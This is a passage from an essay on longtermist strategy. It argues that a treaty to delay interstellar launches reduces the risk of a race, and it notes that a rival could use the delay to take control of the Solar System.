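The 2003 argument therefore supports waiting together far more than it supports waiting alone. If a treaty reduces *q* to almost nothing, even a tiny gain in safety justifies decades of delay. Without a treaty, each side's fear of the other raises *q* for both. The size of *q* depends on what an early launcher could take. With a century's lead, probes travelling at half the speed of light would win only the stars within about 100 light years, and faster probes could still reach the distant galaxies first.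 But a rival that used the same century to gain control of the Solar System could stop everyone else from launching, and a treaty that covered only interstellar travel would not prevent that.
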